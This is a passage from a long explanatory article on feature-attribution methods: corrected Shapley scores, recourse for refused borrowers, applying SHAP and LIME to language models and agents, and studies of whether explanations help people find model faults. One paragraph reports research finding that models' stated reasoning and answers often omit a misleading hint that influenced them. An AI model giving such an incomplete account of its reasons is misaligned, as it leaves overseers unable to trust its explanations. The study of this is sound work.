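Corrected scores also ignore the size of a change. In the regression tree, an output of 3/2 counts as different from 1 just as much as an output of a million would. For models with continuous outputs, someone has to choose how large a difference must be to count. If a difference of 1/2 didn't count, knowing feature 2 would also be enough to guarantee the prediction, and the two features would score 1/2 each.

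The larger problem is the time it takes to check whether a coalition guarantees the output. With 30 yes-or-no features, fixing ten leaves about a million combinations of the rest. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so every known method can take an impractically long time on large cases. The problem is NP-hard even for certain logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be calculated efficiently. They also suggest a faster variant, which replaces the model's output with a yes or no for whether it matches the prediction for the person, then runs ordinary SHAP on that. This variant produced none of the 43 mismatches on the six trees and takes hardly any extra time, but it comes with no guarantee.

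Marques-Silva and colleagues built a program, nuSHAP, that estimates the corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features, as in Shapley's definition, and averages the results over enough orders to keep the estimation error small. Instead of checking every combination, it checks a sample of inputs whose outputs it already has, such as the training data. It treats a coalition as guaranteeing the output if every record in the sample that shares the coalition's values has that same output.

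This shortcut can bring back the kind of error that the corrected scores were meant to remove. In the lender's incomplete file, nobody has both high income and high debt, so every applicant with high income is approved. The corrected scores for the applicant with both would therefore be 1 for income and 0 for debt, even for the neuron that learned the rule properly. A developer would see the same scores for that neuron and the faulty one.

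*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* summarises tests in which nuSHAP took an average of 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per prediction on tabular data. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. Because nuSHAP reused the samples that SHAP had drawn, these figures may leave out much of the time needed to run the model.

The same tests compared the two programs' rankings using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, between 0.05 and 0.41 on the tables with more than 40, and zero on the digits. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the larger datasets but not the smallest. Low overlap confirms that the two scores measure different things, but it doesn't show which is more useful.

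### Whether SHAP is wrong or answers another question

The impossibility theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about any particular model. With the lender's trained neurons, for example, raising income never lowers the output, so if an applicant's high income has a positive score, losing that income would lower the output. But a user can't tell from the score that the neurons behave this way, and has to know it before reading the score like that. The experiments also suggest that the problem isn't limited to curves designed for a proof.

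A more fundamental defence is that SHAP describes how far a prediction departs from an average, not the effect of changing an input. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey distinguish most attributions, which are relative to a chosen reference, from causal effects, which are how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. They consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

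Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They point out that an influential early paper on Shapley explanations promised a contribution of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction. They argue that if the scores don't meet that condition, it is hard to see what they could mean without misleading the people who rely on them.

The defence is mathematically correct. Shapley's rule gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, but feature 2 in the regression tree does add something when feature 1 is unknown. The tree's scores therefore satisfy every property in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. They are also meaningful, since "this prediction is 1/4 above average, and knowing feature 2 accounts for the difference" is an accurate statement about averages. But the tree shows why the scores should not be read as a list of what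 mattered for one person's prediction. It is hard to avoid reading them that way when a lender presents the highest-scoring features to a borrower as the main reasons for a refusal.

### Recourse for a refused borrower

A refused borrower usually wants recourse, meaning a change the borrower could make to get a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues include recourse among the tasks to which their theorem applies. Suppose a lender estimates risk as (x − 0.5)², where x is the share of a credit limit that a borrower uses. One borrower uses 10% and another uses 90%, and the lender refuses both. Both have an attribution score of 0.077 for credit use, so both might receive a letter giving credit use as the reason. The first would have to use more credit and the second less, but neither could learn that from the score.

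Scores can also make a partial change look useful when it isn't. The applicant with low income and high debt gets −1/8 for each. Under the lender's rule, paying off the debt would not change the refusal, even though the equal scores make the debt look like half of the problem.

For such questions, Létoffé and colleagues use contrastive explanations, which list the smallest sets of features whose change could alter the prediction. For the applicant with low income and high debt, the only such set contains both features. For the applicant with high income and high debt, the set contains debt alone. This is closer to what a borrower needs, but it leaves out how large a change has to be and whether the borrower can make it. A set that contains only age, for example, would not help a borrower, who cannot change their age.

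Nearly identical borrowers can also need opposite advice. Suppose a high output on the same curve led to approval, and the lender required at least 0.04. The smallest change that would get a borrower at 0.49 approved is a move down to 0.3, while for a borrower at 0.51 it is a move up to 0.7. An explanation method that always gave similar people similar advice would have to give wrong advice somewhere between them. An abrupt change in the explanation would be correct here, although developers would usually see it as a defect.

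Even correct advice may stop applying when a lender retrains its model, because the ranking of inputs can change. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a credit example in which SHAP can rank income first in roughly half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half. By the time a borrower has spent six months following advice about one model, the lender may be using a retrained one.

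Changing an input can also change the decision without making the borrower more likely to repay. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) points out that SHAP, LIME and even counterfactual explanations, which show an altered input that would get a different output, can give importance to variables with no statistical link to the outcome. In the earlier diabetes example, a patient who reported a bigger breakfast would get a lower estimated risk of diabetes without being any healthier. A borrower may be content with such a change, but a lender that recommends it is helping people get around its own model.

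### Running the model on the change itself

If someone can state exactly which change interests them, the simplest approach is to make that change in the data and run the model again. In the regression tree, changing feature 2 gives 1 and changing feature 1 gives 3/2, which corrects the scores that were the wrong way round. For the lender's applicant with neither point, three runs cover every possible change. A single run also exposes the faulty neuron, which returns 0.99 for an applicant with high income and high debt. That run requires no choice of background data or kernel width.

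Many real questions concern a range of changes. A borrower might want to know how often an increase in income of up to 10,000 would lead to approval, given some uncertainty about the rest of the application. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining such a task precisely and then simply evaluating the model repeatedly, which they report can outperform more complex attribution methods. For changes drawn at random, an ordinary bound shows how many runs a precise estimate needs:

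```
runs needed = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400
```

With that many runs, there is at least a 95% probability that the estimated share of changes that lead to approval is within one percentage point of the true share. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of features. That many runs is not unusual for an explanation. In Patel's experiment on age groups, each KernelSHAP explanation took 60,000 runs, one for every pairing of a coalition with a background record.

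Random queries are much worse at finding rare changes. If only 1 change in 10,000 would get the borrower approved, 18,400 random draws would miss all of them about 16% of the time. The queries also have to describe applications that could exist. A borrower who takes a second job might have a higher income but a shorter time with the current employer, so raising only the income field would test the wrong application. The borrower normally can't run the lender's model, so the lender has to run the queries or give an auditor access.

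A developer who queries the model directly must still decide which changes to test. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has 4,525 possible changes to one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all. With 1,000 features there are more than 166 million, and for a photograph it isn't clear what a sensible change to one pixel would be. In the larger cases, an attribution can help by suggesting which features to try first, but features with high and low scores both need testing. A developer who tested only the features with high SHAP scores would try feature 2 of the regression tree, see no effect, and never test feature 1.

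## SHAP and LIME applied to large language models

Anyone applying LIME or SHAP to a language model first has to decide what counts as a feature, which number to explain, and what it means to remove part of a text. With a loan model, the first two are already clear, because the features are the columns of the loan application and the model returns one number. A language model reads and writes text, which doesn't determine either one.

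### Choosing features, removal and a number

A feature can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole retrieved document. Small units give more detail, but removing one can change the meaning of its neighbours. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains models that read rows of a table as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the token "5" leaves "Age: 0", so the method removes whole fields instead.

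Removal can mean deleting a unit, hiding it or replacing it, and the difference matters even in a ten-word prompt:

```
Applicant has high income and low debt. Approve the loan?
```

Suppose a language model follows the lender's rule and answers "yes". If the software deletes "low", the prompt reads "Applicant has high income and debt", which most readers would take to mean that the debt is high too. The probability of "yes" then falls from 1 to 0. If the software instead replaces "low" with a blank, the debt could be high or low, and the model might give "yes" a probability of 1/2. The word "low" therefore scores 1 with deletion and 1/2 with a blank, because deletion tests the model on high debt and the blank tests it on unknown debt.

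Researchers have tried many ways of removing a token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides the token from the model's attention mechanism, because deleting it would shift the position of every later token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) averages over every token that could have appeared in the same place, which resembles SHAP's use of background data.

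The number to explain is often the probability of an answer the model has already given. The software keeps the answer fixed and adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

```
score = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + ...
```

Suppose the model had answered "Yes, because the debt is low". Replacing "low" in the prompt with a blank might halve the probability of "Yes", lowering the score by 0.69. It might also cut the probability of "low" in the answer to a tenth of its original value, lowering the score by another 2.30. More than three quarters of the credit for "low" in the prompt would then come from the model repeating the word rather than from its decision. Someone who wants to explain the decision should score only "Yes".

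Alternatively, the model can write a new answer each time, and the score is how similar that answer is to the original. *TokenSHAP* (2024) does this for tokens. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the same kind of score for larger units, such as the symptoms in a description of a patient. A similarity score works even if a commercial service doesn't provide probabilities. However, "Approve the loan" and "Do not approve the loan" can get a high similarity score because they share most of their words, even though they are opposite decisions.

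Generating new answers also introduces randomness. Shapley's calculation adds a coalition's value to one feature's score and subtracts it from another's, and completeness depends on these terms cancelling out. Naudot and colleagues show that they may not cancel if the model samples a new answer each time. Storing the first answer and reusing it restores completeness, but makes the model look less random than it is.

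### How removal changes the verdict

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the result of checking an explanation depends on how words are removed from the text. In one example, a model rated "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive". They kept those two words, removed the rest, and compared the result with keeping two random words. When they deleted the other words, the highlighted pair preserved the prediction better than 92% of random pairs, but when they replaced the other words with words from other texts, the figure was only 68%.

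They repeated the test with seven language models on four tasks. In 5 of 28 comparisons, changing how words were removed changed whether the explanation counted as better than chance. In the most extreme case, the explanation's success rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. These explanations came from attention weights and gradients, not SHAP or LIME. But SHAP and LIME also have to remove words, so the problem probably affects both their scores and any test of them.

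In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (April 2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify short sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the standard SST-2 dataset. Kancharla then compared explanations from Integrated Gradients, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across a model's layers) and a version of KernelSHAP. SHAP's scores changed noticeably after small changes to the input's formatting or the background data. Integrated Gradients was the most stable and usually highlighted words such as "wonderful", while attention rollout often highlighted punctuation and structural tokens.

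The finding about background data agrees with the tests on loan data, but the study is weak evidence about large language models. DistilBERT is far smaller than current models, and in this study it only chooses between two labels. Kancharla gives no figures for the variability and didn't test LIME. SHAP also needed reshaped inputs to run on this model, which may have caused some of the instability.

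Kancharla's ranking of the methods is even less certain, because the study judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between how well an explanation matched the words people chose and how well it did in their removal test. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" looks right even if the model relied on something else.

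### A million runs for 20 sentences

Exact Shapley values require one run of the model for each coalition, which means 1,024 runs for the ten-word prompt and 1,048,576 for a text of 20 sentences. At one second per run, the 20-sentence text would take about 12 days. It would require about 21 million runs if results were not stored and reused.

Naudot and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer runs because it varies only a few neighbouring units at a time and leaves the rest of the text in place. With 20 sentences and a window of three, it takes at most 144 runs. The scores no longer have to add up, and the method can miss repeated information. If the first and last sentences both state that the debt is low, at least one of them is always present, so both might score zero.

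The more common compromise is to sample coalitions, as KernelSHAP does. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) scored 15 worked examples in a prompt by adding them in 20 random orders, which took 301 runs instead of the 32,768 needed to test every coalition. The rankings from two halves of the sample had a correlation of only 0.73, so a developer would need more runs to trust small differences in score.

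Newer methods get more information from each run of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It trains decision trees to predict the model's output for coalitions it hasn't tried, then calculates the scores from the trees. It can also score combinations of features, and had lower errors than two leading methods for scoring combinations across 54 datasets, some of them language data. Combinations matter in text because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler (2025) found that scores that included combinations reproduced language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than scores for single features did.

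A simpler score is leave-one-out, the change in output when one unit is removed from the full prompt. It normally takes one run per unit. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt if the effects of removing several tokens together are limited in a certain way. For an error of ε, the number of runs is then proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. They tested the method on a model with about a billion parameters. The method needs the model's gradients, so users of a closed service can't apply it.

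### TokenShapley and single words

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the model for each coalition by calculating Shapley values for a simpler stand-in. It stores each token in the context with a list of numbers that represents the words before it. To explain a word in the answer, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the words leading up to that word. These entries vote for their own tokens, and closer matches get more weight. A coalition is worth 1 if the votes for the answer's word at least equal the votes against it, and 0 otherwise.

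Suppose the model wrote "her debt is low", and the three closest entries in the application are these:

| Stored passage | Token | Weight of vote | Shapley value for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| her debt is | low | 0.6 | 5/6 |
| her income is | high | 0.5 | −1/6 |
| her rent is | low | 0.3 | 1/3 |

The debt entry gets the most credit because it can outweigh the income entry by itself. The rent entry also gets credit because it contains the right word, though it has nothing to do with debt. The scores add up to 1, the value of all three entries together.

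Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11–23% on two benchmarks and scored perfectly on a third. It also takes little compute, because it encodes the context once and needs no further model runs for the coalitions.

But the scores describe the vote, which may differ from how the language model works. Under the method's formula, only a token identical to the answer's token can get a positive score. If the model had answered "Approved" to an application that never uses that word, every token would score zero. TokenShapley is therefore better suited to finding the source of a name, date or number than to explaining a decision.

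### ContextCite and whole passages

ContextCite is closer to LIME. According to *SelfCite* (2025), ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the context and records how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a linear model to the results with Lasso and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and TokenShapley on three open models. One test measured how well each method's scores predict which removals will make the answer less probable, where 1 is the best result. On LLaMA 3 8B, ContextCite scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on three datasets, while TokenShapley scored between 0.12 and 0.39. Trinh and colleagues point out that ContextCite has an advantage here because it fits its scores to the same kind of removal that the test uses. TokenShapley's low result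 still confirms that its vote is a poor guide to what the model would do without a passage.

Another test measured whether the highest-scoring passages helped the model answer correctly. For the larger model, Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context added. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7%, presumably because other passages contained the same information. A developer who deleted the top passage to fix a wrong answer might therefore see no change.

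The number of runs is manageable. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) used 64 removals each time they applied ContextCite. Developers with access to a model's weights can use fewer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and on one with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the difference among the tokens in one backward pass. A passage's score is the sum of its token scores. On six tests that hide facts in a long text, DeltaTrace found 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant evidence than an earlier method, FlashTrace.

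### Answers the model already knows

All of these methods score parts of the input, but a wrong answer may come from the model's parameters. When GPT-3 wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, input attribution could have shown which words of the prompt led to the phrase, but not that the phrase came from a faulty scan.

Knowledge stored in the model's parameters also changes the scores of documents that do support the answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a document that correctly describes a programming command. If the model already learned the command in training, removing the document hardly affects the answer, so the document scores close to zero, as an irrelevant document would.

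To measure this, they trained models on cybersecurity texts and compared each passage's rank before and after training. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three based on texts the model hadn't seen, and adapted four attribution methods to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

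Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, which seems too strong for the low scores, since the answer would have been the same without the passage. The test does show that a developer can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or redundant. If every passage scores close to zero, the developer has some reason to suspect that the answer came from the model's parameters, but can't tell which parameters or training examples are responsible.

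### Long conversations and agents

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking database. In an agent, the text closest to an error is often a consequence of something earlier. Tang and colleagues describe an airline agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the message just before, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. The claim rested on the customer's health reason, given five messages earlier, and on a booking record the agent had looked up long before that.

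The Tokengeist method applies attribution repeatedly. It finds the messages that most influenced a claim, then the messages that influenced those, until it reaches something the user or the system's instructions supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, it goes back to the request that produced it. In 685 conversations, a single attribution found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model, and Tokengeist found 82–94%. Tokengeist also improved a measure that penalises false links, which matters because following more messages would find more sources even if many of the links were wrong. Language models wrote most of the reference answers, though people checked a sample.

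Each message needs its own attribution, so tracing ten messages with ContextCite, at 64 removals per message, would take 640 runs. The result shows where information came from, but a developer still has to find the message where it went wrong.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with reading an agent's log. SHAP and LIME worked reasonably well on a simple classifier of job advertisements, where the ranking of words stayed similar after small changes to the data. For an airline agent, a language model read the log of each run and marked problems such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the booking's state. Losing track was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The paper's percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but elsewhere it reports 22 failures and 28 successes.

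Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a small model to predict success from these marks and explained it with SHAP. The scores showed which problems mattered most overall. They couldn't show where a particular run went wrong, because the marks didn't record the step at which a problem occurred. So the experiment doesn't fairly test SHAP on single steps, but it does show why a developer should read the log first. In the airline example, the log would show whether the booking record contained insurance, which no score for the final sentence can establish.

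### The model's stated reasons

Asking the model for its reasons takes much less computation than any of these methods, and many models already write out their reasoning before they answer. But the text may leave out what determined the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint in the prompt had influenced a model's answer. The visible answer omitted the hint in about 67% of cases, and the reasoning before it omitted the hint in about 12%. Mentioning a hint is an imperfect measure, since the study looked for keywords and a model can mention a hint without using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can also be faithful without naming the hint. Stated reasons can still suggest what to test, and *Thought Branches* (2025) shows one way to test them, by restarting the model from different points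 in its reasoning and measuring which sentences change the final answer.

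## Whether explanations help people find faults

Even a faithful explanation helps with debugging only if the person reading it notices that something is wrong. The evidence on whether people do is mixed. The earliest results, in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, were the most favourable.

### Message headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a well-known collection of internet newsgroup messages to tell those about Christianity from those about atheism. It correctly classified 94.0% of the messages held back for testing. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same quirks, so the test score couldn't reveal the problem. On 1,638 web pages about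 the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored 88.6% on the newsgroup messages and 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers then asked online crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning to choose between the two. Each worker saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six messages, with up to six words per explanation. The workers were generally good at picking the better classifier, and they did best when the explanations came from LIME and an algorithm had chosen messages that together covered the most important words.

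In a second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words to delete, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person. New workers repeated the process on the retrained classifiers for two more rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. When the algorithm chose the messages, the workers deleted about 200 words in total, and accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed.

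These experiments had no group that worked without explanations, so they don't measure how much LIME helped compared with reading the messages alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and still missed the problem, which suggests that reading the messages is not enough.

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background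 as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The students saw the same photographs twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. But a second look alone probably wouldn't have raised the number from 12 to 25. The task was also easier than most debugging, because the snow was visible and explained both mistakes.

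### Faults that nobody expected

A developer usually doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to pictures from other classes. They counted the model as faulty if its prediction changed to the marked class for more than 85% of these pictures, and as sound if it changed for fewer than 10%.

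The researchers tested four kinds of gradient map, rankings of influential training examples, and concept scores, but not LIME or SHAP. Gradient maps highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user defines in advance, such as stripes.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's gradient maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But a developer who looked only at X-rays without the tag would not find the cause, because the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The maps were also unreliable at showing the blur, even in pictures that contained it.

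False alarms were common too. When a sound model was given a hand X-ray with the tag, its maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map. On the dog photographs, the simplest gradient method scored 0.76 for the sound model and 0.71 for the faulty one, so a developer would have suspected both models, and the sound one slightly more. Concept scores did better on false alarms, but they can find a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

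Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a model for use. The scale ran from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". They told some of the participants about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median answers for the faulty model were:

| Explanation | Uninformed | Told about possible signals |
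|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but a median of 3 means they were undecided about a model they should have rejected. Only people who knew about the possible signals and saw concept scores leaned towards rejecting it. Some of the caution was unrelated to the fault, because the ranking of training examples also lowered uninformed participants' median for the sound model from 4 to 3.

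Nobody told the students in the snow experiment what to look for, which seems to contradict this. But they were asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and both of its mistakes pointed to the answer. People judging whether to recommend a model have to think of that question themselves. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical images, notes that methods for detecting such biases also often depend on knowing about them beforehand.

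### Tests that include LIME and SHAP

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested LIME and KernelSHAP, among other methods, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a classifier on birds placed against the sky and dogs placed against a bamboo forest. It learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. Compared with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, close to the 0.62 of a plain gradient map. So both methods can reveal a large, visible signal, at least to someone who knows what the map should show.

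Explanations were much less useful for finding wrong labels. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. For each mislabelled picture, they compared the explanation from the model trained on these labels with one from a model trained on the correct label. The two looked alike for every method tested, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. One likely reason is that an attribution shows which part of a picture influenced the model's output, and a dog is in the same place whether it is labelled "dog" or "bird".

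In the 2020 study, 54 people also acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, this time with gradient maps as the only explanations. They firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most said that the explanation had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in a task where they can't judge the answers themselves.

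Similar tests exist for sound and for tables of data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings of emotional speech so that a model would rely on them. An explanation method that alters parts of a recording, as LIME does with text and pictures, located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, the explanation for a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough a little weight. The paper describes this as reasonable, because a model trained on very few coughs may well react to one. A developer therefore can't conclude from some weight on a cough that the model learned to depend on coughs.

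*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared LIME and SHAP on a fault in tabular data, where two columns hold the same information. A program, in place of a human user, decided whether the fault was present. With SHAP scores, it was right 74.7% of the time when the fault affected 10% of the records, and 99.7% of the time when it affected 90%. With LIME, its accuracy stayed between 54% and 58%, no better than with the model's predictions alone. This is good evidence that SHAP scores contain information about duplicate columns. But the program had 1,000 observations, and a person would rarely study that many explanations.

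### How data scientists read SHAP plots

People found the same fault much harder to spot. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, including a duplicate column for education. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so needs no separate explanation method.

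The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Only 3 of the 11 noticed the duplicate column. They were nevertheless confident that they understood the plots, rating themselves 5.6 out of 7.

One problem was a common mistake in filling in missing data. For 10% of the people with high incomes, Kaur and colleagues had replaced the age with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that being 38 was a strong sign of a high income, and the plots had a spike at that age. Four participants noticed. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's on age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. SHAP had described the model correctly, and the model had learned the data correctly, but the data were wrong. Comparing an explanation with the training data can't expose a fault in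 the data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who again used either SHAP or the GAM. When asked what the score axis meant in a plot of a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately, another 16.4% described it partly accurately, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. People who misread the plots often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These percentages combine both tools, but SHAP users read values from the plots less accurately than GAM users and found the work more demanding.

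About half of the people surveyed saw plots with the feature names deliberately rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct plots. But few in either group mentioned suspicion, and both groups thought the model was about equally ready for use. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. Training may therefore help, though the survey can't show that experience caused the difference.

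### What practitioners do when methods disagree

A developer who doubts one explanation might try a second method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared mostly about the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

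Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, and found it was generally worse for text than for tables. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods removed the same patches from the pictures, so their agreement may come partly from this shared design, and it doesn't prove that either is right.

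Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. In the small regression tree from the discussion of reversed credit, SHAP gives the two features scores of 0 and 1/4. For the same person, LIME with a narrow kernel (w = 0.05) gives them coefficients of −0.40 and 0.10. The methods rank the features' importance in opposite orders because SHAP compares the prediction with an average over all four inputs, while LIME mostly measures the effect of changing one of this person's features at a time. The disagreement is useful because it suggests that the features interact.

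The practitioners in the study seldom treated disagreement between explanations as something to investigate. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was on offer, and Gradient × Input, a simpler method, only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Many of the other reasons were simply that LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data.

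Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is a poor way to debug. If a model has learned something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd, and a developer who chooses by intuition will reject it. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's existing understanding of how things work. Such an explanation may help a customer accept a decision, but a developer looking for faults needs to see where the model departs from that understanding.

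Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of the answers about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations, but only 14 people answered. Seven had a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but there is little sign of an established procedure.

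### Clinicians with biased models

Some regulators hope that explanations will let doctors catch a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, published in 2023, by asking 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases, and 226 of the clinicians received explanations along with the model's predictions. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a chest X-ray the model had used.

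Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Jabbour and colleagues also trained models to be biased, such as one that usually predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not significantly reduce this loss, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

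To use such a map, a clinician would have to notice that the model was relying on bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and decide to ignore a prediction that might still be correct. The clinicians were also trying to diagnose a patient, not test a model. The result is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard in a clinic, but weaker evidence about developers, who can collect hundreds of maps and compare patients of different ages.

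Other medical studies also suggest that explanations add little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a gradient map, but this further gain was not significant. In another, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images reported greater understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME.

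*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation can increase people's trust in a model without helping them understand it, and that most studies of whether correct explanations matter have measured trust. Some experiments found that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts, but they generally compared plainly right explanations with plainly wrong ones, in tasks where people could spot errors by themselves. According to the paper, earlier research had therefore not established whether making an explanation somewhat more faithful helps anyone understand a model. Much of the technical work on LIME and SHAP aims at improvements of this kind.

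### Models simple enough to read

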